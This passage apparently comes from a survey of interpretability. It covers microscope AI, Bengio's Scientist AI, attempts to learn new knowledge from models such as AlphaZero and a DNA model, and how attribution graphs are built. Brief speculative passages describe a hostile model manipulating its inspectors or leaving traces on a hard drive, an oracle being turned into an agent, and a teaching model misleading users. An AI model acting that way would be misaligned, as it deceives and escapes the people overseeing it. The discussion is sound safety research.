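Microscope AI is meant for the third case. Carter and Nielsen's font model is a modest, harmless example, but not a conclusive one, because designers already knew the rule it had learned. Charbel-Raphaël draws a comparison with discovering new mathematics, where even great mathematicians have to explore and cannot just read textbooks.

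The second case is less contradictory than it looks. Researchers can inspect a system that has learned by exploring, though they give up the protection of training on fixed data. They can also do the exploring themselves, as in the medical example, where the model suggests a connection between two blood measurements and people run the trial. This is slower than letting an agent do everything, so the objection becomes another form of the competitiveness argument.

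Charbel-Raphaël also doubted that people could absorb what they read in a model. Learning from a textbook written in English is already hard, and nobody would expect to learn category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, by reverse engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence Tao. People who learn from Go programs study the moves and the programs' evaluations of them, not the weights.

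Olah's answer in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* was that understanding a large network would be laborious but possible. He compared it to turning a compiled program back into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. One of his colleagues explained in the comments that a faithful version should be able to replace the original network without lowering its accuracy. Programmers can work on Linux because no individual has to keep all of it in mind, but they also wrote it for other programmers to read, which is not true of a trained network.

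Charbel-Raphaël argued that readable code could also be dangerous, because if people could rewrite GPT-4 as ordinary code, they could quickly improve it. Olah accepted that interpretability probably speeds up AI progress somewhat, but bet that the safety benefits would outweigh this.

Richard Ngo objected that the wider critique in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* is the wrong way to reason about new science, since nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. He was defending interpretability in general, which is easier than defending microscope AI. Another commenter thought that learning how models think would be extremely useful for research, but was not optimistic about microscopes.

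In a later review of the post, Charbel-Raphaël withdrew or softened several claims about interpretability but still leaned towards the original view of microscope AI. The main exception was a study in which chess experts learned concepts extracted from a chess program. Charbel-Raphaël was impressed by it but expected future general-purpose AI systems to teach people such concepts directly.

### Dangers in training and in reading

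Some commenters doubted that leaving a model disconnected makes it safe. One warned that people who examine what it has learned could still be manipulated, or harmed in ways nobody yet understands. This commenter also thought an isolated model might be more dangerous than an agent that openly controls something, because the agent's faults might show while it was still fairly weak, but the isolated model might show none until it was very capable.

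As an extreme precaution, Byrnes half-jokingly suggested burying the computer in a bunker and training the model under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. People would then cut the power, dig the computer up and inspect the model. Even so, he thought an ambitious model with the wrong goals might have left something on the hard drive to manipulate them. Gurkenglas suggested instead training the model on an abstract game such as Nomic, in which players change the rules as they play, so that it would learn almost nothing about humans. Byrnes replied that this might be safer but would make the model much less useful, since it could not help anyone understand what causes Alzheimer's disease.

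These scenarios are speculative and require a model that is both very capable and hostile, but people can also misread a model that is neither. The face models that linked smiling with looking feminine and the false pictures that Geirhos and colleagues built could both mislead a reader. Charbel-Raphaël adds that interpretability easily gives people a false sense of understanding, and admits to having had it after studying one kind of circuit for five hours.

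People can catch ordinary errors by treating whatever they read from the model as a hypothesis and testing it in the world, as the researchers in the medical example do with their clinical trial. This works when a test is easy to run and a mistake does little harm. It helps less with a decision that people can make only once, and Hubinger expected microscopes to be most competitive for small numbers of important decisions.

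### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues share the aim of gaining knowledge without building an agent, but their plan makes use of the system's outputs. They call the system Scientist AI, and it has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available observations, each with a probability. An inference machine uses these theories to calculate how likely an answer is to be true:

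probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (probability of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

Suppose there are two theories about a disease, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A drug has a 0.9 chance of working under the first and a 0.2 chance under the second. The system would give 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If it relied only on the more likely theory, it would answer 0.9, which is too confident.

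Bengio and colleagues note that this design resembles an oracle, but argue that it would still be safe because a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A completely paralysed person may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its only action would be to report probabilities, and it would have no preferences about the world. Each question would have only one correct probability given the data, so the system could not choose an answer for its effect.

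In the bank example, two different forecasts could each come true, so being correct isn't always enough to settle which one to give. Bengio and colleagues propose asking about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or cannot affect anything. The only correct forecast in that world is that the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Byrnes wanted a system that does not model the consequences of its outputs, and asking an oracle such questions is a way to get that.

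The Scientist AI proposal also addresses a problem that microscope AI would share. A model trained to predict text learns what people write, including their lies and mistakes, so someone who reads the model may mistake a common claim about a disease for a fact about it. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote this" as an observation and the truth of the statement as a hidden cause to infer. It would also express its theories as logical statements about causes and effects, so people could ask for the reasons behind an answer instead of searching for them among millions of features.

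Using outputs makes Scientist AI more practical than a microscope. It could estimate the probability that an agent's action would cause harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit, which people reading a model by hand could never do quickly enough. But using outputs also brings back some of the danger. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding in the results. A microscope has the same weakness in a simpler form, because anyone who has the model can run it and use its predictions.

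The safety guarantees also hold in full only for an ideal version, because a real inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, and suggest using the system as a guardrail for other copies of itself. In 2025 this was still a research plan, so the case for it, like the case for microscope AI, rested mainly on argument.

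### What proponents say now

People who support learning from models in 2025 and 2026 rarely present it as a replacement for agents. Barez and colleagues describe interpretability as a way to learn from a model as well as to audit and control it, but list learning among the reasons to study models "beyond safety applications". A model trained on a difficult task may have found solutions its developers could not anticipate, and researchers might recover them. In *On optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire expresses the same hope for scientific models such as Evo 2, which the Arc Institute trained on genomes, and suggests that these models may have developed ways of thinking about their subjects that go beyond current human understanding. Goodfire applies its own interpretability techniques to these models, so it has an interest in the techniques' success.

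This is easier to defend than the 2019 proposal. A biologist can learn something from Evo 2 whether or not other companies build agents, and the method is worthwhile even if it works only occasionally. But it no longer offers a way to avoid the risks of agents.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, moves further from the original idea. It proposes that language models explain themselves in conversation, as a teacher would. To do this well, the model has to work out what the user knows and what confuses them. This might solve the problem of absorbing alien concepts, since the model could adapt its explanation to each person. But it requires a system that predicts how its words will affect the reader, which is what Byrnes wanted to exclude. A model that is better at teaching could also be better at misleading, so people would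 need an independent way to check what it taught them.

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) questions whether reading a finished model is a good way to do science. Its survey of scientific models finds some successes, including biological concepts recovered from models of proteins, but success is "far from universal". It argues that success is limited because interpretability is about the model and not the world. Developers train the model only to predict, which doesn't require its internals to match the mechanisms that produced the data. A researcher who interprets such a model perfectly may therefore learn a shortcut that predicts well but explains nothing. The paper proposes encouraging scientific knowledge during training instead of looking for it afterwards.

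## Attempts to learn new knowledge from trained models

A person can learn a great deal about a model without learning anything new about the world, so the hope behind microscope AI needs a definite test. An attempt succeeds fully if a person learns something that meets four conditions:

- The person found it by examining the model's internals.
- It is true of the world, not just of the model.
- Nobody knew it before.
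- The model's outputs alone would not have shown it.

The imagined model that predicts a disease from two blood measurements might pass if a clinical trial confirmed the connection, but it would fail the last condition if researchers could have found the connection by changing one measurement at a time in patients' records and watching the predictions. Examining the model's internals would then have saved work, but it would not have been necessary.

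Many findings from trained models don't count as new knowledge because people already knew them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Researchers have also recovered biological concepts from protein models, but these aren't new knowledge if biologists already had names for them. Such results are still useful for checking a method, since one that misses known concepts is unlikely to find unknown ones.

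### A visual feature nobody expected

An early possible success was the high-low frequency detector, which responds to fine detail next to a smooth area. Olah and colleagues called it "perhaps" a small success. They had expected to find curve detectors, which neuroscientists believed animals also have, but had not anticipated this feature.

InceptionV1 has 15 of these detectors in layer 3a. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* works out from the weights how the network builds them. One group of earlier neurons responds to fine textures and another to coarse ones. Each detector has positive weights from the fine group on one side and from the coarse group on the other, and negative weights where the sides are swapped. In simplified form:

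detector = max(0, fine on left − coarse on left + coarse on right − fine on right)

Suppose a bird's feathers fill the left half of a patch and score 3 for fine detail, while a blurred background fills the right half and scores 2 for coarse texture. The detector adds the two scores and outputs 5. If feathers fill both halves, the two fine-detail scores cancel and it outputs 0.

In a photograph with a sharp object in front of a blurred background, this kind of change runs along the object's outline. Eight of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors help to detect boundaries. Similar detectors appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, always about 30 per cent of the way through the network.

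A change from sharp to blurred often marks the edge of an object, but this is hardly new knowledge, since photographers have long used blurred backgrounds. Some neuroscientists raised a more interesting possibility with Olah and colleagues, that biological brains might contain detectors for this change. Nobody had found them as of 2020, when Olah and colleagues wrote that a successful prediction of this kind would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

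### Two-part neurons in the mouse brain

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported something similar in the part of the mouse's cortex that first processes what it sees (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026). They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained a network to predict each neuron's response to any image.

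They then used a version of feature visualization. For each mouse neuron, a program created 20 images that were as different from one another as possible while each still had a predicted response of at least 85 per cent of the strongest predicted response. The next day, the researchers showed these images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons.

For many neurons the images had two parts. One part contained the same pattern in every image, while the other contained the same texture shifted to a different position each time. In about 77 per cent of a random sample of neurons, the shifting part had finer detail than the fixed one. Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. In a release from the University of Göttingen, Andreas Tolias of Stanford University contrasted these neurons, which respond to edges between different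 textures or levels of detail, with the classic cells of the visual cortex, which respond to edges between light and dark.

The evidence for the two parts is strong by both of Hacking's tests. The researchers built new images from an explicit two-part description, and the neurons responded to them 86 per cent as strongly as they had to the earlier set. They responded only 31 per cent as strongly to images that treated the whole area as one shifting texture. Electrode recordings, which do not depend on a microscope, gave similar results.

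The link with object boundaries is less secure, because it rests on the predictive network's responses rather than those of live mice. The researchers took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and its background with different striped patterns. The network predicted that 99 per cent of neurons would respond most to a patch containing a boundary. For 39 per cent, the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in how fine the stripes were. The parallel with InceptionV1 is also inexact, because the mouse neurons need a particular pattern in one part, whereas the artificial detectors accept general textures on both sides.

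The neuroscientists' suggestion was therefore broadly right, which supports universality. But Ding and colleagues found the neurons by searching for whatever variations a neuron would tolerate, not by following up the suggestion, and their method would probably have revealed the two parts even if nobody had examined InceptionV1. The two projects were not completely separate, since Olah and colleagues had thanked Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the mouse study, for discussing connections with neuroscience.

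### Searching AlphaZero for unfamiliar concepts

The chess study that impressed Charbel-Raphaël is the most direct attempt to pass the test. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. They published the final version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

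Chess suits this kind of study because people have recorded their knowledge of the game for centuries, programs play it much better than any human, and ideas are fairly easy to test. There is also some reason to think that strong programs contain unfamiliar concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different model that plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65 per cent in deeper layers. That fits Olah's guess that the concepts of very capable models become alien to people. It could also mean that the deeper layers store familiar concepts in a form the researchers' test missed.

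AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. For any position the search therefore provides a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activations, and looked for directions that could explain these preferences. A direction, or concept vector, has one entry for each neuron and gives every position a score:

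score = sum over all neurons of (entry × activation)

The positions along the preferred line should score higher than those along the worse line at every step, or lower if the plan is to prevent something.

Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 2) along the worse one. The vector (1, 0) separates the lines, with scores of 3 and 4 against 1 and 2. The vector (1, 5) would also separate them, but the second neuron has the same activations in both lines, so it is irrelevant to the difference. To exclude such neurons, the method chooses the separating vector whose entries have the smallest total size. It also compares the preferred line with worse lines that branch off a move or two later, to make it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts.

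To find advanced ideas, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training. One was slightly stronger, by 75 points on the Elo chess rating scale. They kept positions where the two versions preferred different moves.

### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

This produced many vectors, some of which stood for known concepts or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept was teachable. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing one that agreed with the finished version on fewer than one in five of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

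Students trained on a concept's positions learned much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But the first group also did better when tested on random positions, so the concept's positions may have been good training material in general, not only good examples of one concept.

To test for novelty, the researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. They found the main directions in each set of activations and tried to reconstruct every concept vector from each:

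novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's, so errors of 0.5 and 0.3 give a score of 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games also covered more independent directions than human games did, 8,269 compared with 7,857.

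This is a reasonable filter but an indirect measure of human knowledge, because players may understand an idea that rarely appears in their games. The comparison also relies on AlphaZero's network to represent human play, and that network may not represent everything people see in a position.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

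| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The total rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move of a bishop to e3, a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where it provokes Black to push a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad exchange by the usual piece values, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand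 and two of four afterwards, and described one of its ideas as "not natural".

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had few participants. They calculated that players solved on average 0.85 more puzzles per concept after studying, with a standard error of 0.12. That probably understates the uncertainty, since the usual formula gives at least 0.3 if the 13 concepts count as separate observations. The improvement is still larger than chance alone would often produce, but four puzzles per concept is a very coarse measure, and some of the new puzzles may have been easier.

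The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. After seeing many strange solutions, the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but thought it less likely with top players, who look for unobvious ideas anyway. A second group could have studied surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concept vectors. If that group had improved just as much, the vectors would have added nothing to the teaching. The researchers made a similar comparison for their AI students, using random positions, but not for the human players.

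The study comes close to meeting the four conditions. AlphaZero is so strong that its preferred moves are probably good, and the grandmasters found the ideas at least partly new, although they often combined familiar elements. The study is weakest on the role of the internals. The vectors determined which positions the grandmasters saw, but the grandmasters studied only positions and moves, which are AlphaZero's outputs. They never saw a description of a concept, because the method doesn't produce one. When the researchers tried to describe a concept themselves, they admitted that it was not clear what its examples had in common, so the grandmasters may have learned something that neither they nor the researchers could state.

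### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from early 2026, examines Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA. The training data also recorded methylation, a chemical change to DNA that affects how genes work without altering their sequence.

Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dying cells. Prima Mente processed these fragments with Pleiades, then trained a classifier on the results to detect Alzheimer's disease. The samples came from 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis. The classifier worked well, but its predictions did not show which property of the blood it relied on. Goodfire expected this property to be methylation, which earlier research had linked to the disease.

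Goodfire first found that the last layer's activations accurately encoded both the methylation and the length of a fragment. This did not show which of the two the classifier used, so Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

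When Goodfire reduced the network's activations to three dimensions, DNA fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve. The curve changed shape noticeably at certain lengths, including 167 base pairs. This is the typical length of the DNA wrapped around a single nucleosome plus a short connecting stretch. Nucleosomes are the protein spools that package DNA in a cell.

Goodfire checked the finding by building a simple statistical classifier that used fragment lengths directly. The company calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. It built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from, then tested all of them on 25 people from a separate study. Each classifier's score is the chance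 that it ranks a random patient above a random person without the disease, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information used | Score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length alone did best of the three, but the intervals overlap too much to tell from 25 people which is really best. The combined classifier scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests it had not just found a general sign of brain disease.

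Researchers have not established whether the finding is true of Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability shows what drives a model's predictions, which could be the disease or how researchers collected the data. Age is another possible explanation. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, which covers 1,446 people, reports that the sizes of DNA fragments in blood change with age. The patients and healthy people in Goodfire's training data were well matched for age, which reduces this risk, but the test group differed from the training group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. On a page about its work with Prima Mente, Goodfire describes the biomarkers as still undergoing experimental validation.

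The finding is new only in a limited sense. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to look for early disease, and Goodfire says nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's. A researcher who knew the cancer work could have tried it without a neural network. Someone could also have altered fragment lengths in the model's input and watched the diagnosis change.

Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", or deciding which of many possible signals to investigate first. The evidence supports this description better than a claim to have discovered a biomarker. The team had expected methylation to matter most, and interpreting the model gave them a reason to test something else.

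### Knowledge gained from outputs

The mouse study produced the best-established discovery among these cases, without anyone having to interpret the network's hidden layers. Each output of the network predicted the response of one real neuron. The program used the weights to calculate how to change an image, but the researchers learned about the neurons by looking at the finished images and testing them on mice. They used the network as a fast, approximate substitute for a mouse, which let them try far more images than they could have shown a real one.

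Chess players have also long learned from outputs by asking programs to evaluate positions, and people have extracted some of AlphaZero's ideas just by studying its games. A famous example from Go is move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which anyone watching could see and which surprised Lee and the commentators. Schut and colleagues object that people who study games by hand interpret them through concepts they already have, so they may overlook the most unfamiliar ideas. This is a good argument for searching a model's internals automatically, but their study did not compare the two methods.

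Mathematicians have even less need to look inside a model. AI systems have proved statements that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and the proofs are text that people can read. If a proof is in a suitable formal language, a program can check every step. A proof's correctness does not depend on how the model found it. Such a proof is true and new, and it fails the test only because nobody obtained it from the model's internals, so the test is a poor measure of a result's value to science. If a correct proof is hard to follow, a mathematician can ask the model for a clearer one.

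If a language model wrote that fragment length is a sign of Alzheimer's disease, researchers would have to test the claim on many more patients. They have to do the same with a medical claim they infer from a model's features. Examining the model's internals can help them choose which claims to test.

Examining a model's internals is most useful when the model cannot express what it has learned. AlphaZero produces moves and evaluations, and the Alzheimer's classifier produces a diagnosis, but neither can explain itself in words as a language model can, though a language model's explanation is another output that may be wrong. Researchers can still experiment on such a model from outside by changing its inputs, but they have to decide what to change, and tuning curves have the same limitation. A team that expected methylation to matter might have varied methylation and never thought of fragment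 length. Goodfire found a factor it had not thought to vary by searching the model's features.

Interpreting a model can also show why an accurate prediction might be untrustworthy. Once researchers know that the Alzheimer's classifier relies on fragment length, they can check whether age or sample handling explains the difference in length. They would have no reason to check this if they knew only that the diagnosis was correct.

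This makes interpretability a useful addition to running a model, but microscope AI was originally meant to offer more. Its safety case depends on not using the model's outputs. But the grandmasters learned by studying AlphaZero's moves, and the classifier was worth examining because its diagnoses were accurate.

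## How an attribution graph is built

Anthropic's AI microscope starts from the next word a language model produces and works backwards to the features that led to it.

### From neurons to learned features

The circuits in *Zoom In* connect neurons, but most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, so a circuit diagram of them would be hard to read. In 2023 researchers began using sparse autoencoders, the tool Gorton later applied to InceptionV1, to find better units in language models. Sparse autoencoders have since been used on production models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, according to an August 2025 joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues with researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

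Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has learned three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could describe the activations as 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes active features, so it favours the second description, which needs only one active feature even though both neurons are active.

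A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents, but not how the model computes one layer's features from another's. This computation is hard to trace through the MLP neurons in between, because they respond nonlinearly and the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the neurons with features that predict the MLP's output from its input. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to trace how features influence each other on single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their attribution graphs as essentially the same.

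### Training the cross-layer transcoder

Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature belongs to one layer, where it reads the running list of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer. It can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

The encoder determines how active a feature is:

activation = JumpReLU(encoder · running list)

The encoder has one weight for each number in the list, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. JumpReLU leaves the total unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero.

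The decoder determines what the feature contributes. Each feature has a separate decoder for every layer it writes to, and the transcoder adds up the contributions:

rebuilt output of layer L = sum over features in layers 1 to L of (activation × decoder for layer L)

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = sum over layers of ‖rebuilt output − true output‖² + λ × sum over features of tanh(c × decoder length × activation)

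The first term measures inaccuracy. The second penalizes active features, with a weight λ that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If *c* and the decoder length are both 1, tanh gives 0.46 for an activation of 0.5, 0.995 for an activation of 3, and almost exactly 1 for an activation of 10. The penalty barely increases as a clearly active feature gets stronger, so it is close to a count of active features. Including the decoder length prevents training from reducing the penalty by combining tiny activations with huge decoders.

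Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. The largest has a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent and an average of 88 active features per token. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on about 16 billion tokens, has an error of 21.7 per cent with 235 active features.

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, but researchers can then use it on any number of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU.

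Features that write to several layers make the graphs shorter because they can replace steps that models often repeat in layer after layer. Models may repeat these steps because the numbers in the running list grow as layers add to it, so older information has to be amplified again and again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduces these to features in layer 1.

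The shorter, cross-layer graph can also be wrong. In the longer one, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, so if it also happens in the original model, the graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

### From a rough substitute to an exact copy

To make the replacement model, researchers replace the language model's MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions and leave attention unchanged. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's for 50 per cent of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

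Even so, a substitute that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original. Errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones, and the transcoder learned only from inputs from the real model.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected copy for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record:

- the attention patterns, which set how strongly each position draws on itself and each earlier position;
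- the normalization denominators, numbers by which the model divides its running list to control its size;
- the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version, at every layer and position.

The copy treats the attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants, and adds the differences between the MLP outputs and the transcoder's outputs as error terms. If one number in an MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder gives 8, the error term is 2.

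This copy reproduces all the original's activations and outputs exactly. A bad transcoder would also give an exact match, with larger error terms, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, such as a tangent line, which matches a curve exactly at one point but may be far from it elsewhere. Likewise, the copy and the original may respond differently when researchers change something inside them.

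### How the edges get their numbers

Fixing the attention patterns and denominators also lets researchers measure one feature's direct influence on another. Suppose attention carries 0.6 of some information from "Dallas" to the word "is". In the original model, changing the Dallas features could also change the 0.6, so no single weight would describe their effect. With the 0.6 fixed, doubling the Dallas features doubles what arrives at "is". Dividing by a fixed denominator is also linear, and the transcoder has already replaced the nonlinear MLP neurons.

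The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. For an edge from feature *s* to feature *t*, the calculation is:

edge = activation of s × weight from s to t

weight from s to t = sum over the layers s writes to before t of (decoder of s · route · encoder of t)

The route represents all the changes that attention and the running list make to the decoder's numbers on the way to *t*. A single calculation backward from *t* gives all the edges into it. These edges add up exactly to the total that *t* receives before JumpReLU, so they fully account for its activation on that prompt.

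An attribution graph treats some quantities as fixed and doesn't explain how they arose. An edge can show that information moved from "Dallas" to "is", but not why attention moved it there. Error terms appear in the graph as influences on features, with no account of what produced them. By default, the graph leaves out inactive features, even if the answer depended on something suppressing them.

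Part of each weight is the same for every prompt because it comes from what *s* writes directly into the running list, without going through attention. This part resembles the weight between the wheel and car detectors in InceptionV1, and researchers would like to use such weights to map a model's general mechanisms. But Ameisen and colleagues found most of these connections hard to understand. Millions of features share one running list, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. For example, many of the largest weights for a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear connection to games.

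Ranking pairs of features higher when they were often active together made the list more sensible, but it also moved up some connections whose actual weights were tiny. The method worked better on the narrow subject of two-digit addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could leave out all the features that were rarely active.

### A small graph for Dallas

When Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it might first identify Texas and then find the capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. An attribution graph can show both possibilities. In an example with invented numbers, the Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and the feature for the word "capital" has an activation of 3.

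| Edge | Activation of source | Weight | Value of edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas to Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Texas to Austin | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Capital to Austin | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Dallas directly to Austin | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Error term to Austin | – | – | 1 |

The Texas feature receives 2, which is above its threshold, so its activation is 2. The score for "Austin" is 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8. Dallas contributes 4 of the 8, more than through its direct edge alone, because it also contributes through the Texas feature.

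The real graph has a similar shape but more steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that Dallas features promote Texas features, while features for "capital" promote features for saying the name of a capital. Both routes lead to features for saying "Austin". A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the graph contains both the two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

### Pruning, and the share that runs through error terms

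About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the answer.

To calculate influence, they ignore the signs of the edges and convert the edges into each node to shares that add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of a node is the sum over all its paths to the answer. In the invented graph, Dallas has a share of 1/8 in Austin directly. It also supplies all of the input to Texas, which has a share of 3/8, so its total influence is 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2. If the matrix *A* contains all the shares, one calculation covers paths of every length:

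influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The default setting keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80 per cent of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary, and other researchers have used different ones. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for instance, uses 80 and 95 per cent.

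Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than error terms, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error terms. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of two features, and error terms supply 10 per cent of the input at each of the three steps from token to answer. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

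Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a graph of a sentence that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The replacement score means that 39 per cent of the influence on the answer begins in error terms that nobody can interpret. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was nearly the same at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of this difference, since they have more steps where error terms can enter. These figures are for one sentence and are not averages.

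Pruning removes still more of the explanation. In a graph for another prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues counted the removed nodes as errors and obtained these results:

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

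A person can study 27 nodes far more easily than 236, but the smaller graph accounts for much less of what the model did.

### Grouping features by hand

Many pruned graphs still contain hundreds of nodes. Researchers label each feature using the text that activates it, the words it makes more likely and its neighbours in the graph. They then combine related features into groups called supernodes.

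One of their prompts introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", which the model abbreviates to "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers group the three together. The same features might belong in separate groups for a prompt where their differences matter.

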